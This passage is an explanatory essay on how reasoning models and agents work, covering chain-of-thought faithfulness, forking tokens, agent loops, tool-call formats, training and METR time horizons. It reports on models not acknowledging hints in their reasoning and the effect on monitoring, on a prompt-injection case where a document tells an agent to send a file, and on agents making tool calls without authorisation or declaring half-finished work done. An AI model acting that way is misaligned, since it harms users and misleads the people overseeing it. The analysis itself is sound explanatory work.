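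The finished chain usually contains the answer, so the model only has to find and copy it. Shuffling the sentences therefore changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the chain. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME problems, the model solved 33% of the problems, and the answer already appeared in 38% of the shortened chains. This is good evidence that the models worked out hard answers while writing, but it doesn't show that every sentence helped.

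On easy questions, much of the chain may be unnecessary. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They tried to predict each final answer from part of the chain in three ways:

- training a probe on the model's internal vectors
- making the model answer immediately
- asking another model whether the text so far indicated an answer

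On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the answer couldn't be read from the text until later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually, at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1 and at less similar rates for GPT-OSS. Stopping once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

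Boppana and colleagues call the unnecessary reasoning "performative", but a model could produce the same pattern without pretence if it were trained to write a chain of reasoning before every answer. Some signs of deliberation were also meaningful, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in answers where the probe also showed a large change in the model's internal prediction.

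Faithfulness in the stricter sense is harder to achieve. In a common test, researchers insert a misleading hint into a question and check whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints influenced the answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user in 55.4% of the cases, and in neither place in 11.8%.

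Following a hint usually takes little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. But Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when following a hint takes more computation than one forward pass allows, the model has to do some of that computation in its chain of thought, where a person or program can read it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated their experiment on 11 models from 6 families and found that the pattern generally held.

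The same work compared five kinds of cue at three levels of difficulty. It found no correlation between how much a model needed its chain of thought to follow a cue and how often it mentioned the cue. People who monitor an agent's reasoning therefore have some grounds to expect a long calculation to leave traces there, but if the agent doesn't mention a simple influence, they can't conclude that it was absent.

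### Forking paths

When a model writes an intermediate result, the text doesn't record how uncertain the model was. Suppose it gives "130" a probability of 55% and "140" a probability of 40%. If it samples "130", the text looks the same as if the model had been certain, and the rest of the calculation starts from 130.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find the tokens where such choices matter most:

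1. The model answers a question once. At each position, the software records up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%.
2. The software goes back to each position and tries each of these tokens in turn. The model writes the rest of the answer 30 times for each one.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from every continuation.
4. The researchers weight the answers by their probability and look for positions where the mix of answers changes abruptly. They call the tokens at those positions forking tokens.

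They used this method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks: coin flips, joining the last letters of names, two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of knowledge questions, and short stories. The number of questions was small because the analysis needed about a million generated tokens for each one.

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before the 34th token, continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The model's 34th token was "Mia", and almost every continuation after it ended with Mia Sara, an actress born in 1967. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to very different answers. By the last token, the model's confidence in its answer was close to 100%, so measuring confidence only at the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

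Some of the other forks were more surprising than the one where naming the wrong person led to the wrong answer. In a word problem about electricity use, GPT-3.5 had written "weekly consumption". Its most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". The correct answer was $21.

The mix of answers changed abruptly more often on some tasks than on others. This happened in 63% of responses for the last-letter task, 43% for MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), between 27% and 32% for the two mathematics sets and the other knowledge set, 7% for stories, and 0% for coin flips.

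Forking-paths analysis shows that the eventual answer can remain open until a particular token is drawn. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may decide what to say as they write, but the forks don't establish this. A model might represent two possible solutions in advance, each tending to go with a different wording, and the bracket could then determine which one it continues. The rhyme experiments also show that some models represent a later word before they reach it.

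GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it answered these questions with short chains of thought. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied three newer open-weight reasoning models. They cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. They left out questions that a model could answer correctly without a chain.

A model's confidence in an answer usually rose in one large jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the biggest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next biggest. The answer usually stayed the same after that sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. Gemma-4-26B often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its chain of thought, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes became confident in one answer and then changed to another.

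The researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on the 2025 AIME problems to check that the two parts of the chain differed. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly mattered more, but changing half the numbers in the later text still altered the answer in 28% of cases. Scalena and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the later text as having little or no influence. In much of it, the model is also rechecking its work. A check that confirms a correct answer doesn't change it, but the same check might have caught a mistake.

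### Training on the uncertain tokens

Forking-paths analysis is too expensive to run on every answer during training. A cheaper approach is to look for positions where the model was uncertain about the next token. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, and 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. The earlier choice between "read", "edit", "stop" and "delete" has an entropy of about 0.95 at a temperature of 1.

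Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the next token was almost certain, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step in the reasoning. Word endings and pieces of code or mathematical expressions had the lowest entropy, because the preceding text largely determines them.

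In the GRPO example, every token of a correct answer received the same positive weight. Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO, but updated them only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. They tested the trained models 16 times on each problem.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
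| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on a fifth of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them for the smallest model, and better for the larger ones. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on the other four fifths, its performance fell sharply. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning leaves most next-token distributions nearly unchanged.

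The reason the larger models improved is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that concentrating on uncertain tokens keeps a model trying different approaches for longer during training. The models also wrote longer answers, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain. Qwen3-32B's average answer on AIME 2024 grew from about 9,600 tokens to 12,200. There is little evidence from other model families. Llama-3.1-8B also did better with the new method, but it scored so poorly with both methods that Wang and colleagues consider the result less convincing.

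Wang and colleagues also call their high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but uncertainty about the next word doesn't always mean uncertainty about the answer. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, point out that a model may split its probability between "company" and "company's". The entropy is high, but the two continuations mean almost the same thing.

Their alternative starts with the tokens that have the highest entropy, replaces each with other likely tokens and lets the model finish the answer several times. It keeps a position only if enough of the new answers differ from the original. They used it on models that judge whether two figures in a company's reports refer to the same fact. In one example, the positions it kept included the choice between "2024" and "2023" as the date of a figure, and between "different" and "consistent" in the conclusion.

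This is a good objection to treating every uncertain token as a turning point, but a weaker one to the training result. The method can work even if many of the selected tokens only affect the wording, as long as the selection includes the tokens that affect the answer. Pang and colleagues tested only tokens with high entropy, so they can't tell how many tokens that affect the answer were left out.

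## How a stream of tokens becomes an agent's actions

A language model can only produce text, so it has to write a request to open a file or run a program. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

### A run from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a shop's software because one of its tests fails. A discount of 10 on an order of 100 should give 90, but the program returns 110. By the end of the run, the model's context might contain the following, in this order:

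| Part of the context | Content | Source of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Work only in this project, and ask before deleting files | Harness |
| Tool descriptions | "run" executes a command, and "edit" replaces text in a file | Harness |
| Request | The discount test fails, please fix it | User, through the harness |
| Reasoning | The error message should show what is wrong | Model |
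| Tool call | run: the discount test | Model |
| Tool result | Expected 90, got 110 | Harness |
| Reasoning | The program may be adding the discount | Model |
| Tool call | run: print the file cart.py | Model |
| Tool result | The file's text, including "price + discount" | Harness |
| Tool call | edit: change "price + discount" to "price - discount" | Model |
| Tool result | File changed | Harness |
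| Tool call | run: the discount test | Model |
| Tool result | 1 test passed | Harness |
| Final message | The program now subtracts the discount, and the test passes | Model |

The harness requested output from the model five times, once for each tool call and once for the final message. Each time, the model continued the whole text up to that point.

Much of an agent's context is text that the model didn't write. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 transcripts of agents typing commands in a terminal. About 45% of the tokens were the terminal's output.

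### The agent loop

The loop that produces such a run takes only a few lines:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat:
    output = generate(model, context)   # token by token, until a stop token
    context = context + output
    if output contains a tool call:
        result = execute(output)
        context = context + result
    else:
        return output                   # the final message
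```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first sends the model an input containing instructions, tool descriptions, a note on file and network permissions, the current folder and the user's request. After each tool call, it adds the call and the result to the end of the input and sends the whole input to the model again.

Each new context normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its stored calculations. Codex therefore avoids rewriting earlier text. For example, if the current folder changes during a conversation, Codex adds a message naming the new folder and leaves the message naming the old one in place.

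### How the harness recognises a tool call

The model processes the whole run as one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each part begins and ends. OpenAI (2025) documents one such format, called Harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Every message has a header that names its source, which can be the system, the developer, the user, the assistant (the model) or a tool. The model's messages also name a channel. One is for reasoning, one is mainly for tool calls, and one is for text the user will see.

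In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The harness adds the start of an assistant message, and the model writes the rest:

1. It writes a sentence of reasoning, that it needs the weather function, and ends that message.
2. It starts a new message, whose header names the tool-call channel and the function "get_current_weather".
3. It writes the function's input in JSON, with "San Francisco" as the location.
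4. It writes token number 200012, which means that the call is complete.

The harness stops generating when that token appears. It reads the function's name from the header, converts the JSON into values and runs the function. It then inserts a message from the tool, reporting sun and 20 degrees, and opens another assistant message for the model to continue. If the model writes token 200002 instead, its reply is finished.

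Sampling from next-token distributions therefore determines whether the agent calls a tool, which tool it calls and what input it gives. If "get_current_weather" has a 95% probability at the point where the header names a function, about one run in twenty will call a different function.

Some formats use ordinary text instead of special tokens. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), models wrote search queries between two ordinary text tags. When the closing tag appeared, the harness stopped the model, sent the query to a search engine and inserted the passages it found. If the output contained neither a search nor an answer, the harness itself inserted the first-person text "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

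Special tokens have a security advantage over ordinary tags. For tool calls, Mistral AI uses control tokens that users can never insert. If a user types the name of such a token, the tokenizer should encode it as ordinary text, with different token numbers.

### Training on transcripts

Models learn these formats from transcripts of complete runs. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually count only the agent's own tokens in the loss. The tool results stay in the context but are not prediction targets, a practice called masking. Zhang and colleagues' formula covers training both with and without masking:

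Loss = −(Σ log pᵢ over A + λ Σ log pᵢ over O) / (|A| + λ|O|)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives token i. A is the set of tokens the agent wrote, O is the set of tokens in tool results, and |A| and |O| are their sizes. Setting λ to 0 masks the tool results, and setting it to 1 makes them count as much as the agent's own tokens.

The simplest reason for masking tool results is that an agent never has to write them. In reinforcement learning, training on them can also teach the model the wrong behaviour. If the discount repair had failed and received a low score, training would have lowered the probability of "Expected 90, got 110" after the test command, even though that output was correct and the model didn't choose it. If the repair had succeeded, training would have made the model more likely to write test results itself.

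Jin and colleagues measured the effect of masking on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model answered 43.1% correctly when trained with masking and 34.3% when trained without it. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which trained a smaller model to use several tools, removing the masking made the reward collapse.

More recent work suggests that masking also throws away useful information. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the reward only to the agent's tokens but added an ordinary prediction loss for the terminal's output. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 2.7% at the first attempt with reinforcement learning alone and 5.2% with the added loss. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 5.2% to 10.8%. A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert runs, barely improved with the added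 loss.

These results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, whose training without masking used the reward to make retrieved text more or less likely. *ECHO* instead trained the model only to predict what its commands would produce. The weight of the prediction loss has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues used 0.05, and at 0.2 some training runs collapsed into actions whose results were easy to predict but useless. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) similarly warns that learning to predict noisy output can use up training capacity without helping the agent choose actions.

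Zhang and colleagues instead included tool results in the loss during supervised fine-tuning, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. After both stages, Qwen3-4B solved 7.2% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5.6% when tool results had been masked. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse at the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks when given 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

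Such gains may not come from learning how the environment behaves. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested related methods with mismatched tool results instead of the true ones. Models still solved more tasks within 64 attempts, even when the reward carried no information about the environment. They also considered more actions and got stuck in loops less often, which may explain part of the improvement.

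### From ReAct to current agents

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the pattern of reasoning, acting and reading the result that most agents still follow. They used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without training it to be an agent. The prompt contained one to six examples of solved tasks, written as a series of thoughts, actions and observations (tool results), and the model continued a new task in the same style. For factual questions, its possible actions were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

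On a fact-checking test, the model was right 60.9% of the time with ReAct, 56.3% when it reasoned without tools and 58.9% when it used tools without writing thoughts. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia pages, it scored 27.4% with ReAct, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. In a sample of these answers that Yao and colleagues examined by hand, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. But 23% of ReAct's failures followed unhelpful searches, and in others the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

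*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the original explanation for these gains. It found that success on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based household game, depended mainly on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the new task. Replacing words with synonyms could change the results.

Current agents depend much less on examples in the prompt, because they learn the format during training. They usually write tool calls in JSON between special tokens instead of as lines of plain text. They can also take many more steps. Fewer than 1% of ReAct's correct answers to the multi-page questions took seven steps, while Bolin notes that a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. Training now also masks the observations, whereas Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models to predict them as well.

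### When a token takes effect

A model can correct a wrong word in an answer in its next sentence, but a wrong word in a tool call takes effect as soon as the harness executes the call. If an agent deletes the folder "reports" when it should have deleted "reports-old", acknowledging the mistake in its next message won't restore the files.

In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ALFWorld. The model generated its own runs, and training raised the probability of tokens to which a teacher model assigned a higher probability. When the researchers then tested the model on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, it often acted before it had the information or permission it needed.

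In one case, the model asked for the customer's user ID and, in the same output, called the lookup tool with "sara_doe_496", an example ID from the tool's description. The harness executed the call, and the customer never received the question. A separate model reviewed the transcripts and found that in 55.8% of runs the agent called a tool before it had the necessary information or authorisation, up from 0.5% before the training. The share of tasks completed fell from 41.5% to 6.6%.

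A likely explanation is that in ALFWorld an agent gets new information by acting, while in customer service it sometimes has to wait for a person. When Kong and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of task, it completed 68.9% of the customer-service tasks and the reviewer found no premature calls. The 55.8% comes from a small model with unusually narrow training, so it is weak evidence of how often commercial agents make premature calls.

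A failed lookup does no harm, but the same mistake could cancel an order before the customer had agreed. The harness controls whether the model's calls run, so it could reject any call that comes with a question to the user, or require approval for actions that are hard to undo.

Permissions also limit the damage. Codex restricts what its own shell tool can do, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), points out that the risk grows when an agent has broader or longer-lasting permissions than its task requires.

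### Stopping as a prediction

The tokens a model generates determine when a run ends. When the model writes a stop token, the harness checks whether the output contains a tool call. If it doesn't, Codex shows the message to the user and waits, whether the message is a report of success, an admission of failure or a question.

In the discount example, the model reran the test after its edit. It could instead have written "I've fixed the discount", which is a plausible sentence after a code change. The loop would have ended in the same way, even if the edit was wrong. Chen and colleagues list "declaring a half-finished job done" among the ways agents fail on long tasks.

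Kong and colleagues describe a task in ALFWorld where the original Qwen3 model had to find a bowl and put it on a coffee table, but gave up after searching some empty drawers. A version trained on mathematics problems with a programming tool went on to search the dining tables, found the bowl and completed the task. Across all ALFWorld tasks, this training raised the success rate from 12.9% to 40.2% and the average number of calls from 13.0 to 18.9. The trained model also repeated itself less, so the gain didn't come only from continuing for longer.

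The opposite failure is never stopping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that responses grow without limit if the model can't choose the end token during reinforcement learning. Many harnesses therefore set their own limit, such as the 16 turns Shrivastava and colleagues allowed.

Training strongly affects how likely the model is to stop. A reward based on running the tests penalises a false report of success, while a grader that only reads the final message might reward one. The rule that a message without a tool call ends the run is part of the harness, and developers can change it, for example by requiring the tests to pass first.

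### Invented tools and arguments

A model generates the name of a tool or file the same way it generates a birthday. If it has neither learned nor read the right name, a plausible invented one can still have a high probability. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent in a household game kept inventing actions because it failed to register that the sink contained no pepper shaker.

A harness can easily catch an invented tool name by checking it against the list of available tools, and then return an error message. It can also prevent invented tool names with constrained decoding. A call that names a file that doesn't exist usually produces an error too, and the model can then look for the right file.

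An invented value is more dangerous when it happens to be valid. The ID "sara_doe_496" matched no customer, so the tool returned an error. If it had matched one, the agent would have received a stranger's details and no error. The harness could prevent this by allowing lookups only for the customer in the current conversation.

Like invented birthdays, these mistakes come from the model's probabilities rather than from writing one token at a time.

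### Instructions and data in one stream

The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of every document the agent opens reach the model in the same sequence of tokens. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to send the file to someone else. The harness inserts that instruction as part of a tool result, but the model may follow it and write a call that sends the file. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone adds the text on purpose.

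Control tokens between messages mark who each message is from. In OpenAI's format, this determines which instructions take priority, with the system first, then the developer, the user, the assistant and finally the tools. Control tokens also make it harder for a document to imitate a message from the user.

But the model learns this order of priority from training, and nothing in the network enforces it. Text in a tool result has to be able to influence the next tokens, or the agent couldn't use what it reads. The agent also can't ignore every instruction in a file, because a coding agent may need to follow a project's notes on how to run its tests.

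Xu and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text when both arrive in one context. They cite analyses suggesting that this weakness may be permanent and that developers should design systems to withstand some confusion rather than expect to prevent all of it.

A model processes instructions and data in the same stream of tokens, so a harness can't separate them by labelling the text more clearly. The harness can reduce the consequences, for example by not giving a file-sending tool to an agent that reads outside documents.

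### What leaves the context

A long run can exceed the model's maximum context length, so the harness has to remove some of the text. It can cut the oldest part or replace the history with a shorter version, which developers call compaction.

Early versions of Codex compacted a conversation when the user asked. The model wrote a summary, which replaced the earlier history. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically once the context passes a set length. OpenAI's server returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that is meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Bolin doesn't report how much information compaction loses.

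A detail left out of an ordinary text summary stops influencing the model. If a user says early on, "Don't change the tax rules", and the summary omits this, the model's next-token distribution is from then on the same as if the user had never said it. The agent may then change the tax rules without any sign that it is breaking an instruction.

Harnesses also remove text before the context is full. OpenAI tells developers using gpt-oss to drop the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer, but to keep it while the model is still making tool calls. If the user later asks why the agent chose a particular fix, the model has to answer without its original reasoning. It may still write a convincing explanation based on the code and its earlier message.

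Xu and colleagues' survey gives examples from older agents with short contexts. In the party game Werewolf, agents that had lost part of the history treated dead players as alive. An agent for testing computer security kept working on minor problems because it had lost track of its overall progress.

An agent can save important information in a file, but the file affects the model only after the harness or a tool call puts its text back into the context. The agent also has to know that the file exists, so the file helps little if the summary doesn't mention it.

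The model sets the maximum length of the context, and the harness determines what goes into it. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish the length of a model's context from the memory of the whole system. An agent can complete a long task with a short context if its harness keeps the right information. Even a model with a very long context has no information from yesterday's session unless the harness supplies it.

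## Whether errors compound over long tasks

An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one run. According to a well-known argument, agents must fail on long tasks because even a small chance of error at each token makes a long error-free text very unlikely. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version to a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

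### The exponential argument

Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer. The first token is then fine with a probability of 1 − e, the first two with a probability of (1 − e)², and so on:

P(n correct tokens) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, the chance of getting 200 tokens right is about 0.13. For 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000.

The same formula gives the length of task that a system can manage. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to the success rate s that the user wants, and taking logarithms, gives:

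H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A step can be a token, a tool call or any other unit, as long as p refers to the same one.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors out of ten and lets a system complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. Because the gain is less than one percentage point, someone who looked only at accuracy per step could think that progress had almost stopped. Tasks must be much shorter when high reliability is required. A system with 99.9% accuracy per step can complete a 693-step task half the time, but to succeed 99% of the time it is limited to tasks of about 10 steps.

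The formula would apply equally to a language model and to a person who had to make 200 decisions in a row and could never correct one. Its relevance to agents depends on three assumptions that Miranda lists: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from an error.

Reasoning models' results are hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of a ruinous error at each token. The version of Qwen3-32B that Wang and colleagues trained on high-entropy tokens solved 63.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, with answers averaging about 12,200 tokens. For the formula to give that result, e, the chance of a ruinous error at each token, would have to be about 1 in 27,000. So either ruinous errors are that rare or at least one of the formula's assumptions is wrong.

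### Constant and independent errors

There is an exact version of the formula that needs none of the three assumptions:

P(no error in n steps) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the chance of an error at step i given no earlier error, which statisticians call the hazard. The equation is the chain rule again, so it holds for any system. It reduces to LeCun's formula only if the hazard is the same at every step.

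The risk of error varies a lot between tokens in real text. Suppose a 200-token answer contains 20 difficult tokens with a 5% risk of error each, and the other 180 have a risk of 0.01% each. The chance of an answer without errors is 35%. Now suppose the answer grows to 2,000 tokens but still contains only 20 difficult ones, perhaps because the model writes out more routine code. The chance falls to 29%. Extrapolating from the short answer at a constant error rate per token would have given 0.003%.

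Even with risk spread unevenly across tokens, the exponential forecast would have been right if the number of difficult tokens had grown in proportion to the length. The effect of length on reliability therefore depends on how many difficult decisions a longer task adds, and some long tasks add many.

Errors are also not independent, because some tasks suit a model better than others. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and has a 2% risk of error at every token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, as in LeCun's example, but it completes 200 tokens without error 51% of the time instead of 13%, because its mistakes are concentrated in the half of tasks where it almost always fails.

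Dependence between errors can also hurt performance if one mistake makes the next more likely. This can't change the chance of an error-free run, since the run stops being error-free at the first mistake. This dependence matters only if the model can recover from mistakes.

### What recovery changes

A different token is often still correct. In the Thinking Machines experiment, some answers gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and others as "New York City", and both are correct. A coding agent can likewise fix a bug with any of several edits. So e must be the chance of leaving the set of acceptable answers, which is much smaller than the chance of departing from one particular answer.

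Even an agent that leaves that set may get back, for example by reading an error message, noticing that a total looks wrong or rerunning a test. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose that at each step, an on-track agent goes off track with probability 0.01 and an off-track agent gets back with probability 0.2.

In the long run, as many agents leave the track at each step as return to it. If q is the share on track, then 0.01 × q = 0.2 × (1 − q), so q = 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95%. For an agent that starts on track, the chance of being on track after n steps is 0.952 + 0.048 × 0.79ⁿ, which settles at about 95% within about 20 steps.

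| Steps | Chance of no error so far | Chance of being on track |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same agent. It almost certainly makes mistakes in a run of 1,000 steps, but they last only five steps on average.

This model is as idealised as LeCun's, because it assumes that every mistake can be repaired. If one mistake in a hundred is instead permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the share of runs without a permanent failure falls exponentially, as LeCun's argument predicts. But it takes about 7,300 steps for half the runs to fail, instead of 69. LeCun's argument is therefore sound for errors that can't be undone, and an agent's reliability over a long run depends much more on the rate of those errors than on the rate of all errors.

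Miranda proposes testing which model better fits the success rates of real systems as their outputs get longer. The systems would include a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a proof and lets the language model try again when a step is invalid. Miranda argues that if the recovery model fits better, people should compare language models with and without a verifier rather than give up on generating text token by token.

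### Older bounds from imitation learning

Before language models became common, robotics researchers encountered the same mismatch as exposure bias. It arose in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. A car trained on recordings of good driving may drift towards the edge of the road, where it has little guidance because the expert never drove there.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a system trained to imitate an expert errs with probability ε in situations the expert visits, it can get up to T²ε more steps wrong than the expert over a task of T steps. The limit grows with the square of T because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it that can go wrong as a result. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 10 extra wrong steps for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200.

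This is a worst case, and later work found ways to avoid it. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell had the learner act while an expert labelled the right action in the situations the learner reached. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little further loss. Nie's experiment, in which a teacher continued openings written by a student model, used a similar idea.

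In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that a model trained only to copy an expert doesn't have to do worse as tasks get longer. Their result assumes that the model is trained with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, that the total score for a task has a limit that doesn't depend on the task's length, and that the policy doesn't become harder to learn as tasks get longer. Training on an expert's text therefore doesn't by itself make errors grow with the square of the length, though it can still leave a model poor at recovering from mistakes.

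### METR's time horizon

The best-known data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The agent is usually several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because it takes fewer actions.

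METR estimates a horizon in three steps:

1. People with relevant experience attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six, and a program scores the results. METR also looks for runs that scored well by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and reads off where it crosses 50%.

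The curve is log-logistic, with the formula S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 29% of the tasks had no usable human timings, so METR relied on an expert's estimate of how long they take. METR chose tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

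GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes on the larger suite. GPT-5's horizon on the smaller suite was 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR measured it in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because even the larger suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

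On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The times people need for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

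The length of task that agents can complete has grown from minutes to a week in a few years, which rules out any fixed limit on the length that token-by-token generation can handle. This growth is still compatible with success rates that decay exponentially with task length, because under the horizon formula small reductions in the error rate produce large gains in length.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting the human attempts that failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

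METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Faisal reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's older, easier tasks. Using internal company data, the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the 80% horizon for real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. These are one person's adjusted figures, but the gap is large enough that it isn't safe to treat a horizon as the amount of ordinary work an agent can do unsupervised.

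### A half-life for agents

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a constant hazard. An agent would have the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

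This is LeCun's formula with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

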